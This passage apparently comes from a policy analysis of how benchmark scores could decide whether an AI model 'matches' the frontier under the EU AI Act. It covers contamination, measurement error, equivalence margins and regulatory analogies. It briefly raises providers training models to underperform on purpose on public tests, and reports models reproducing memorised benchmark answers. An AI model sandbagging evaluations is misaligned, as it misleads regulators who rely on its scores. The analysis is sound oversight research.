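Replacement benchmarks can fail too. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. If the Commission had written SWE-Bench Pro into a delegated act, it would have needed another act to remove it.

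Frequent benchmark changes make forecasting harder for providers that notify the Commission before training, because they may have to predict their models' scores on tests that the Commission will have dropped by the time training ends. The Commission could reduce this problem by judging each notification on the benchmark set in force when it was submitted. It would also need to run some models on both the old and new sets, so that changing the tests did not accidentally shift the threshold.

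It would be easier to keep up if the regulator held new tests in reserve and replaced a benchmark whenever it stopped separating models, with the six-monthly review as a backstop. Building that reserve is the expensive part. Epoch AI argues that a new reasoning benchmark now has to give up at least one of four convenient features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks at which human experts beat AI. This generally takes more time and money, which is awkward for a proposal that prefers cheap tests. There are exceptions, such as Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, which began at a staff retreat and on which top models scored only about 40% in May. AI can also speed up the work of building tests, a subject that two of Epoch AI's benchmark researchers discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

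### How answers get into a model

Contamination can easily happen by accident. Developers train models on text and code from the public web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. A model can also learn answers from the material used to build a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects, so a model can learn a fix from a project's code or release notes without seeing the benchmark.

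A developer can also deliberately train on a test, which Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit, or keep choosing the version of a model that scores best on well-known tests. The second practice doesn't put answers in the training data, but it can inflate scores in much the same way, and developers face commercial pressure to do it. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review in which Eriksson and colleagues examined about 110 studies and identified nine kinds of problem with benchmarks, including a competitive culture in which a high score may matter more than the insight the test was meant to provide.

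One way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can reproduce benchmark material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models on each SWE-bench Verified task, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash output details of the problem and the exact change that fixed it. This proves exposure, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected or how much the exposure changed scores.

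Success on a faulty task can also be a sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. One task's tests required a setting with a particular name that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, slightly more than the best score's six-point rise over the previous six months. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, so 6.2 points is not a measurement of contamination, but it is enough to decide a close comparison.

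Testers can also write variants of a question that change its names or numbers but keep its difficulty the same. A model that memorised the original answer will tend to do worse on the variant. Or they can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, described on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, allows this because it keeps adding new problems from programming contests. If the model does much better on the earlier problems, it may have memorised some of them. But the later problems may simply be harder, so testers should check whether models with different cut-off dates drop at the same point.

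As noted earlier, open-weight models have a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could be because their developers tuned them more closely to public tests, but the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

### Which way contamination pushes the result

How contamination affects a parity finding depends on which model has seen the answers. In a hypothetical case, the reference model can solve 80% of a benchmark's questions, the candidate can solve 74%, and the regulator allows a shortfall of five points. A contaminated model has also memorised the answers to a random 20% of the questions.

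| Contaminated | Reference score | Candidate score | Gap | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.0 | 74.0 | 6.0 | No |
| Candidate only | 80.0 | 79.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Reference only | 84.0 | 74.0 | 10.0 | No |
| Both | 84.0 | 79.2 | 4.8 | Yes |

When only the candidate is contaminated, it can appear to match a model that is clearly stronger. If only the reference model is contaminated, its inflated score sets the threshold too high, and a candidate that really matches it may go unclassified. When both are equally contaminated, the weaker model gains more because it had more wrong answers to correct, so the gap shrinks and a false match becomes more likely.

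A newer candidate model has often had more chance than the reference model to be trained on an old public test. Contamination will then tend to raise the candidate's score relative to the reference model's, which favours classifying it as a systemic-risk model. Inflated scores help a provider advertise its model, but a provider trying to stay out of the systemic-risk class would want to show that its own scores are inflated.

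A provider would have a reasonable legal argument for discounting memorised answers, because Article 3(64) compares capabilities and a memorised answer is weak evidence of the capability the question was meant to test. If the reference model's "recorded" score also depends partly on memorised answers, the regulator should correct that score before using it to set the threshold.

### Secret tests and self-assessment

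Keeping benchmark questions secret helps prevent contamination, but providers also need to compare their own models with the frontier, because classification can apply before an official decision. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want providers to have access to every question if they are expected to assess their own models. They also suggest that the authority could hold hidden test sets or run hidden benchmarks through an online service.

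Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because it had the tasks, the tests and the reference solutions. If a secret benchmark had the same share of broken tasks, a provider might lose its case because of questions that nobody outside the authority could check. Whether the provider has a right to see the evidence in a dispute is a separate legal question, but the audits are a practical reason to give it access. Eriksson and colleagues recommend well-documented, transparent benchmarks, but they also recommend tests that change over time to prevent gaming and contamination.

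Some existing tests offer a compromise by keeping only part of their material private. Kelly and colleagues have published about 20% of their questions. Artificial Analysis uses a physics test, CritPt, whose solutions are private. If only the solutions were private, a provider could look for ambiguous questions and run its model on them, but someone else would have to mark the answers.

The most workable arrangement for the Act would be a public test set for self-assessment and a hidden set of the same type and difficulty to check the results. The Commission would publish the reference model's score on the public set so that providers could compare their own. It would use the hidden set when a case was close or a public score looked suspicious. A much higher score on the public set than on the hidden one would suggest contamination, and a much lower score might mean the provider had trained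 its model to do badly on the public set.

The hidden questions would not stay secret forever, because when testers run a closed model on its provider's servers, the questions pass through the provider's systems. The Commission would need either an agreement that the provider won't keep them or a fresh set for each important test. It could publish the used questions afterwards so that providers could look for errors and ask for a corrected score.

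## How much of a score difference is measurement error?

A benchmark score contains some error even if every question is sound and no model has seen the answers. Testers ask a limited number of questions, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. When a candidate trails the reference model by two points, the regulator has to work out whether it is weaker or just had worse luck. The error can come from:

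- the choice of questions, because another set of equal difficulty would have suited each model differently;
- the answers, because language models choose their words partly at random;
- links between questions, because ten questions about one passage tell testers less than ten about different passages;
- the graders, whether people or AI models, who make mistakes;
- the test software, which may cut off an answer or misread it.

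Randomness in a model's answers can reverse a published ranking. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Grading errors can create a score difference that asking more questions would not remove. According to guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, a language model often marks the answers in automated tests. Suppose an AI grader wrongly rejects 2% of one model's correct answers and 5% of another's, perhaps because of the second model's layout. Two models that both deserve 80% would then score 78.4% and 76%.

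The effect of software is harder to isolate. The research group METR enlarged its set of tasks, switched to different test software, and then re-estimated the results of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new figures generally fell within the old error ranges. But the two testers mentioned earlier ranked GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 in opposite orders on the same benchmark, GPQA-diamond, and software or other test conditions may explain why.

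### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the Joint Research Centre data, GPT-4o answered 43.9% of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. The standard error of that score is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), which is 0.035, or 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so this one runs from 37% to 51%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the standard error would require four times as many questions.

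What counts as the true value depends on the purpose of the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above estimates the error in generalized accuracy. The error in benchmark accuracy is smaller because the choice of questions doesn't contribute to it. On GPQA-diamond, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

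Generalized accuracy fits Article 3(64) better, because the definition compares capabilities, and a capability in science is more than the ability to answer 198 particular questions. A lawyer could argue that the capabilities "recorded" in the leading models are scores on particular tests. On that view, a regulator could establish smaller differences but would learn less from them about what the models can do.

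The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and it can greatly understate the error when they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, accounted for the links between questions on the same passage in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error almost doubled.

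Published error bars may be too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 3 points would actually be between 5 and 7.5. Error bars also follow different conventions. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 uses 95% intervals in one chart and standard errors in another, where the bars are about half as long for the same uncertainty. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

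### Testing both models on the same questions

Judging parity between two models requires knowing the error in the gap between their scores. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is larger than either score's own standard error.

Testers can reduce measurement error by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. If model A gets 120 of 200 questions right and model B gets 110, the gap is five percentage points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of that gap is 4.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +15, so B could still be the better model.

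Now suppose that both models were right on 104 of the questions and both wrong on 74. Only 22 questions separate them, of which A alone got 16 right and B alone got 6. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.3 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5, so the same two scores are now reasonable evidence that A is ahead. The error shrinks because an unusually hard set of questions hurts both models, and that shared bad luck cancels out when testers subtract one result from the other. In general:

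Standard error of the gap = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

Here a and b are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results on individual questions. When r is zero, pairing doesn't help.

For the same reason, overlapping error bars do not prove that two models are equal. *TraceDance* (2026) tested nine models on 107 benchmarks built from records of real agent work. Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 33.5% (interval 28.7% to 38.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 29.3% (interval 24.8% to 34.0%). These intervals overlap by more than five points, but the interval for the difference between the models runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead.

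To do this, a regulator needs question-by-question results for both models, and companies' headline scores don't include them. The candidate model's provider can supply its own results but probably not a rival's. The Commission would have to obtain the reference model's results or produce them itself.

### What repeated runs can remove

Running a test several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. Even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two-thirds, which lowers the standard error by 42%.

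Repeating runs reduces measurement error less when a model consistently passes or fails the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chances of success on the mixed third were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, randomness in its attempts would account for only about 22% of the variance, and unlimited runs per task would lower the standard error by about 12% compared with one run.

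Miller advises against lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, even though this can also make answers more repeatable. On a true-or-false question, a lower temperature can turn a 60% chance of success into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure, so the score depends even more on which questions the testers happened to choose. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem by fixing the temperature at 1 and averaging three runs of GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

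Pairing and repeated runs reduce different errors, so they work best together. For a paired test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA-diamond, Miller estimates that the smallest gap detectable four times out of five is 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 with ten. One of his inputs is slightly too high (1/9, where his own formula gives 1/12), and correcting it lowers the figures to about 12.9 and 6.8. GPQA-diamond alone therefore can't reliably detect a five-point gap under these assumptions.

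### Very small tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest saving money on SWE-bench Verified by running only 50 of its 500 tasks. For a model that solves 80% of them, this raises the standard error of its score from 1.8 points to 5.7. A regulator who compared two such models by their overall scores, rather than task by task, could not distinguish them unless the scores were about 16 points apart.

The usual formula also becomes unreliable with so few tasks. If a model solves all 50, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true success rate were known to be 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 94% would also solve all 50 about one time in 20. The 1.96 rule depends on the central limit theorem, and the title of a position paper cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using that theorem with fewer than a few hundred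 data points. Testers can instead calculate intervals from the probability of each possible number of successes.

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares models with people on 37 reasoning questions. Its best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but after allowing for the small samples of questions and people, the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile.

### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

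In the Joint Research Centre example, GPT-4o sets the threshold with a total score of 0.993, and Mistral Large falls short with 0.942. To check whether measurement error could explain the gap of 0.051, one can multiply the standard error on each test by that test's weight in the scoring formula. The table does this for GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error | Weight | Error in the total |
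|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 73.5% | 0.4 points | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 points | 3.27 | 0.115 |
| MATH-level-5 | About 1,300 | 47.6% | 1.4 points | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 points | 1.98 | 0.046 |

The published scores are consistent with single runs of the two short tests. GPT-4o's scores correspond to 87 correct answers on GPQA-diamond and 148 on HumanEval, and Mistral Large's correspond to 83 and 142. The sizes of the two larger tests hardly affect the result.

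If the errors on the four tests are independent, the standard error of GPT-4o's total is the square root of the sum of the squares in the last column, or about 0.13. GPQA-diamond contributes 80% of the variance. The same calculation for Mistral Large gives 0.13. The gap between the two totals then has a standard error of 0.18, more than three times the gap itself, and a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.41.

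Pairing would narrow that interval, but not nearly enough to make a gap of 0.051 statistically significant. That would require a correlation of about 0.98 between the errors in the two totals. Single runs could hardly produce a correlation that high, because each model's answers vary randomly, independently of the other's.

The line between these two models therefore falls within measurement error. The data are compatible with Mistral Large being somewhat weaker than GPT-4o, equal to it or somewhat stronger. Without pairing, the same is true of four other models, two of which the example classifies as matching (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B) and two of which it does not (GPT-4o-mini and Amazon's Nova Pro). How a regulator should treat such cases depends on the margin it allows and on who bears the burden of proof.

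### Why the proposal's noise test is not reassuring

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how their ranking responds to noise by adding random errors to every score, with a typical size of 0.025 (2.5 points) in one test and 0.05 in another. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was 0.97 with the smaller errors and 0.91 with the larger ones, which means that 9 and 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order, respectively.

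Hobbhahn and colleagues describe these errors as big, but the smaller ones are realistic. An error of 0.025 on each of the four tests changes a model's total by about 0.13, the same as the sampling error calculated above. With errors of this size, fewer than 2% of all pairs changed order, but GPT-4o and Mistral Large would swap about 39% of the time if the weights stayed fixed. The overall figure is low because most of the 33 models have scores that are far apart. A regulator needs to know how often noise moves a model across the threshold, which they could have counted in the same simulation.

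### An error in the reference score

The line also contains error. A regulator that fixed it at 0.993 would be treating GPT-4o's total as exact. If GPT-4o had answered 83 GPQA-diamond questions correctly instead of 87, its total would have been about 0.927, and Mistral Large would have matched it. That four-question difference is well within one standard error, which is seven questions. An unlucky result for the reference model lowers the line for every candidate, and testing the candidates more carefully does not correct that.

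Using the highest score as the threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose five frontier models would each average 80% on tests like GPQA-diamond. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will average about 83.3%. A sixth model of the same ability would score, on average, more than three points below the best score and would have a one-in-six chance of beating it. With ten frontier models, the best score would average 84.4%.

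This bias is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because an easy set raises every score. But a composite frontier made from the best score in each domain would repeat the bias in every domain. A regulator can avoid the bias by choosing the reference model, then retesting it on new questions and using only the new result.

### Many comparisons, many chances to be wrong

The one-domain reading has the opposite bias, because it gives a candidate several chances to match the frontier by luck. If each test has a 5% false-match rate and the domains are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 19% with four domains and 40% with ten. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With ten domains, this would limit each test to a false-match rate of 0.5%, and testers would need more questions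 to recognise a real match.

The every-domain reading makes false failures more likely. A model that really matches the frontier and has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent domains would pass in all ten only 35% of the time. An overall comparison avoids both problems because it needs only one test.

Similar errors can arise when the regulator ranks existing models to decide which are the most advanced, before it considers a candidate. Six models make 15 pairs, so a few apparent differences may be due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and found that claims about their order held up only after accounting for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

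A regulator could rank groups of models instead. *TraceDance* drew 5,000 random samples of its benchmarks and recalculated the ranking for each. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the samples, while the next four models moved between second and fifth place. It would make little sense to treat the second-place model as part of the frontier and the fifth-place model as outside it.

### The error bars on METR's time horizons

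METR's "time horizons" show how large measurement error can be for the strongest models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, just below the bottom of that range.

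The interval is wide mainly because of the choice of tasks. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, grouped into roughly 80 families of similar tasks, and none took longer than 30 hours. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and works out the horizon for each sample. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Saturation therefore increases this kind of measurement error, as well as shrinking the gaps between scores. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities in AI research and development were becoming harder to measure.

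METR's intervals do not account for every choice in the analysis. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Leaving out the public tasks would have cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 12 hours to just over seven. The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error in the times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

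A parity test is less vulnerable to this kind of systematic error because it compares two models. If every task took people half as long as METR believes, both horizons would halve and the ratio between them would stay the same. Random errors in the task times do not fully cancel. METR thinks they mainly inflate the horizons of the most capable models, which would make a slightly weaker candidate seem further behind than it is.

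METR also calculates each model's interval separately. To compare two models, a regulator should instead calculate an interval for the ratio of their horizons, using the same tasks for both models in each random sample. This would cancel some of the luck in the choice of tasks, as pairing does for exam questions.

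## How close to the frontier is close enough to match it?

If a candidate model scores 77% and the reference model scores 80%, the regulator has to estimate how much of the gap is due to chance and then decide how large a real gap to tolerate. Statisticians call the largest tolerable shortfall the margin. The Act does not set one, and a strict reader could argue that "match" allows no shortfall.

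Suppose, though, that the margin is zero and the regulator requires proof, with a 5% risk of error, that the candidate is at least as good as the reference model. A candidate of exactly equal ability would then pass only one time in 20, however many questions it answered, because it would need luck to score clearly higher. Only better models would pass reliably, so "match" would add nothing to "exceed". A zero margin works only if the regulator presumes a match and requires proof of a shortfall.

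### Finding no difference does not prove a match

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two models are equally good (the null hypothesis). Testers keep this assumption unless the data contradict it strongly enough. If they keep it, the models may be equal, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart.

If the reference model can solve 80% of tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified and the candidate 68%, a comparison of their overall scores on the 50-task version from the previous section would find no significant difference about 70% of the time, though few people would say that a model 12 percentage points behind matches the frontier.

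EU food law already deals with this problem. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* requires a company that wants to sell food from a genetically modified crop to test for both difference and equivalence in field trials. If the difference test finds nothing, the company may conclude only that it has insufficient evidence of a difference. To claim equivalence, it must assume that the crops differ by at least a set amount and then disprove that assumption.

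### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Let D be the candidate's true score minus the reference model's, and let M be the margin.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What the data show if they reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | D = 0 | The models differ |
| Equivalence | D ≤ −M or D ≥ +M | The models are within M of each other |
| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −M | The candidate is less than M behind, or is ahead |

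The usual way to test equivalence is to run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a shortfall of M or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a lead of M or more. With a 5% risk of error in each test, running both is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for D lies between −M and +M. A non-inferiority test uses only the first test.

The non-inferiority test is the right one for "match or exceed" because the definition has no upper limit. Suppose a candidate leads the reference model by eight points, with a standard error of 1 and a margin of 5. The 90% interval for D runs from 6.4 to 9.6, so the candidate would fail an equivalence test because its lead is larger than the margin. Medicines regulators often need the upper limit, since a copy that delivers too much of a drug can harm patients.

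### A three-point shortfall and a five-point margin

Suppose the candidate scores 3 points below the reference model and the margin is 5 points. The 90% interval for the difference extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of −3.

| | Standard error of 2 | Standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for D | −6.3 to +0.3 | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| Is the candidate measurably worse? | Not shown, because the interval includes 0 | Yes |
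| Is it within the margin? | Not shown, because the interval extends below −5 | Yes |

If the standard error is 2, the candidate could be slightly ahead of the reference model or more than six points behind it, so the data don't establish whether it is worse or whether it matches. If the standard error is 1, the candidate is measurably worse than the reference model but still matches it, because the difference is small enough to tolerate.

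If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, reducing the standard error of the difference between them from 2 percentage points to 1 raises the number of questions needed from about 840 to about 3,400. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would reduce both figures.

The result also depends on the confidence level. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026, uses 95% intervals, while the crop regulation uses 90%. With a standard error of 1, the 95% interval runs from −4.96 to −1.04, so the candidate barely passes. With a standard error of 1.1, it would pass at 90% but fail at 95%.

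### What happens when the data settle nothing

When the standard error is 2, whether the model belongs in the class depends on the null hypothesis. If the regulator presumes that the model falls short, the model stays out because nobody has proved a match. If the regulator presumes a match, the model is included because nobody has proved a shortfall of more than five points.

The range of undecided results grows with the standard error:

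| Standard error | Result needed to prove a match | Result needed to prove a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 3.4 points behind | More than 6.6 points behind |
| 2 | Less than 1.7 points behind | More than 8.3 points behind |
| 4 | More than 1.6 points ahead | More than 11.6 points behind |

Whoever benefits from the presumption therefore has a reason to prefer small or noisy tests. Suppose the Commission has to prove a match using tests that the provider runs. If the candidate is exactly as good as the reference model, the Commission will succeed about 80% of the time with a standard error of 2, but only 35% of the time with a standard error of 4. The provider could double the standard error from 2 to 4 by using a quarter as many questions.

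If the provider has to prove a shortfall, the incentive reverses. A model that is really ten points behind has the same 80% chance of getting out of the class with the larger test and 35% chance with the smaller one, so its provider would want to pay for the larger test.

A minimum test size would limit this problem. The crop regulation requires field trials at eight or more sites, normally with at least four results per crop at each. An AI regulator could similarly disregard any comparison with a standard error above a published limit.

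The crop regulation also allows four conclusions rather than two. If the whole interval is within the limits, the crop is equivalent, and if the whole interval is outside them, it is not. If the interval crosses a limit, the company must report that equivalence is more likely than not when the average is within the limits, and less likely than not when it is outside them. Under these rules, the noisier test in the example would show that a match is more likely than not. If every value of D was equally plausible before the test, the chance that the candidate is within five points is about 84%.

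### Insensitive tests

Random noise in a test makes any conclusion harder to prove, but some flaws make two models look more alike than they are, which makes it easier to conclude wrongly that they match. The European Medicines Agency discusses this problem in terms of "assay sensitivity", a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. A badly run trial that can't tell an effective drug from a weaker one may make the weaker one look just as good.

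Broken tasks can also shrink the gap between two models' benchmark scores. Suppose the reference model solves 80% of sound tasks and the candidate solves 73%, but 40% of all tasks are broken and neither model can pass them. The scores become 48.0% and 43.8%, and the gap falls from 7 points to 4.2. With enough tasks, the candidate would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin and count as a match. Saturation can shrink the gap too, so a regulator could collect thousands of answers, get a very narrow confidence interval and still wrongly conclude that the models match.

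Drug trials can guard against this by including a placebo group. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, something is wrong with the trial. A benchmark comparison could include an older model known to be well behind. If that model also scores within five points of the reference model, the test can't support a finding that the candidate matches.

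### Margins based on medical harm

Companies that sell generic medicines, which contain the same active substance as an existing product, do not have to repeat all the original clinical trials. They usually give both products to volunteers and compare how much of the drug reaches the blood and its peak concentration there. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Investigation of Bioequivalence* (2010) requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products to lie within 80% to 125%. An international guideline replaced parts of that text for standard tablets and capsules in January 2025, according to the agency's *Investigation of bioequivalence* page.

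The upper limit is 125% because the comparison uses ratios, and 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so the average must usually be much closer to 100% than the 80% people often assume is allowed. A generic with a ratio of 93% and an interval from 88% to 98% delivers measurably less of the drug than the original and still passes, like the candidate in the more precise test above.

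The regulator sets these limits, and the company has to show that its product meets them. The European Medicines Agency explained in an earlier draft that the limits exist to ensure similar safety and efficacy. The agency narrows the range to about 90% to 111% for drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous.

For drugs whose blood levels vary a lot in the same person, the bioequivalence limits on the peak level can widen. *On the leveling-off properties of the new bioequivalence limits* (2011) describes a cap on this widening and an additional check to stop very different products from passing. Without such safeguards, a margin tied to variability would make it easier for products to pass when measurements were noisier.

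Biosimilars are close copies of medicines made in living cells, but they can't be exact. Developers may therefore run a trial that compares patients' outcomes. The developer proposes a margin for the difference in outcomes in the trial plan and must justify it, and the European Medicines Agency judges whether a difference of that size would be medically acceptable. The agency warns that such trials can miss real differences, for instance when patients on the weaker product take more of another medicine to compensate.

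Three of the agency's rules on margins would transfer well to AI:

- The company must fix the margin before the trial, because a margin chosen afterwards could be fitted to the result.
- It may not justify a wider margin by pointing to advantages it expects in other respects, such as fewer side effects.
- If a trial of feasible size can't support an acceptable margin, the company should admit this and not pick a margin that the trial can meet.

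The rule on timing is hard to follow for AI because many scores are already public. In the Joint Research Centre example, Mistral Large's total is 0.051 below GPT-4o's. A regulator choosing between margins of 0.05 and 0.06 would know it was deciding whether to include Mistral Large. It could avoid this by setting the margin first and applying it only to new tests.

The agency also describes how to derive a margin from past results. Suppose earlier trials show that the established drug beats a placebo by between 10 and 16 points. With a margin of 4, a new drug that passes should keep at least 60% of the cautious estimate of 10. A regulator of AI models could use the previous generation of frontier models in place of the placebo. If the current leader is at least 10 points ahead of that generation, a margin of 4 would mean that a matching model had made at least 60% of the advance. This would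 prevent the previous generation from qualifying, but it would not show that the remaining shortfall was unimportant. The agency raises the same objection to drug margins justified only as a fraction of the benefit.

### Margins based on natural variation

The limits for genetically modified crops come from the differences among ordinary varieties with a history of safe use. The European Commission requires companies to grow at least six such varieties across the field trials and calculate the limits from how much they vary. If ordinary maize varieties differ widely in some nutrient, a modified maize is allowed to differ by a similar amount. The company bears the burden of showing equivalence.

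By analogy, the margin for AI could come from the spread among frontier models. This has some appeal, since a model that trails the leaders by no more than they differ from each other is hardly separate from them. But there may be only two or three leaders, which is too few to estimate a spread. Two of the invented frontier models discussed earlier both averaged 81.25, so their overall spread was zero even though they differed by four to six points in every domain. Adding a weaker model to the group would widen the margin, so any dispute about which models belong to the frontier would also affect the margin.

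### Equivalence without a number

Under US law, a manufacturer can get a moderate-risk medical device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The law sets no numerical margin for equivalence. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Congress wrote these criteria, the manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the FDA decides whether the device meets them.

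The main problem is drift across successive comparisons. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the pre-1976 devices from which all later predicates descend. The Institute also describes a 1990 law that let manufacturers use newer devices as predicates and so build chains of comparisons. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain from a test for illicit drugs, through software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, to a test that identifies where a cancer started. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

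*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, going back seven generations on average. Of the 74 meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that had been recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Descent doesn't prove that a new mesh has the same flaw. The Institute of Medicine did not find a public health crisis, but it recommended replacing the clearance system because equivalence to a device whose safety was never assessed can't establish that a new one is safe.

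The same drift could happen with AI models. Suppose the best model scores 80 and a model that scores 75 counts as a match. If the regulator then treats the second model as one of the most advanced, a model that scores 70 also counts as a match. After seven such steps, the threshold has fallen by 35 points. The Commission's view that high-impact models are "amongst" the most advanced makes this mistake easier. Generic medicines largely avoid drift because each company compares its product with the original, not with another generic. Two generics can still differ from each other by more than either differs from the original. If one delivers 90% as much of the drug as the original and the other delivers 110%, the second delivers 22% more than the first.

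The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 takes a stricter approach to equivalence. A manufacturer may rely on clinical data from another device only if the two are similar enough in technical, biological and clinical terms that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this, and for riskier devices an independent certification body checks it. As adopted, the regulation also requires makers of implants and other high-risk devices who rely on a competitor's device to have a contract giving them continuing access to its technical documentation. This prevents claims based on guesswork, but competitors have little reason to sign. AI providers would have a similar problem if they needed a rival's answers to each benchmark question.

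### The Monsanto case

The closest legal precedent is the EU's 1997 regulation on novel foods, under which a comparison with existing foods determined which new foods needed a full risk assessment. A company could market some foods made from genetically modified crops just by notifying the Commission, if they were substantially equivalent to existing foods in composition, nutritional value, metabolism, intended use and undesirable substances. A national food assessment body could provide proof of equivalence.

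Monsanto and other companies used this procedure for maize products such as flour, after the UK's assessment body found them equivalent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-236/01* (2003) reports that an Italian institute later detected traces of modified protein in the flour. The institute did not think the traces were dangerous, but Italy suspended sales and the companies sued.

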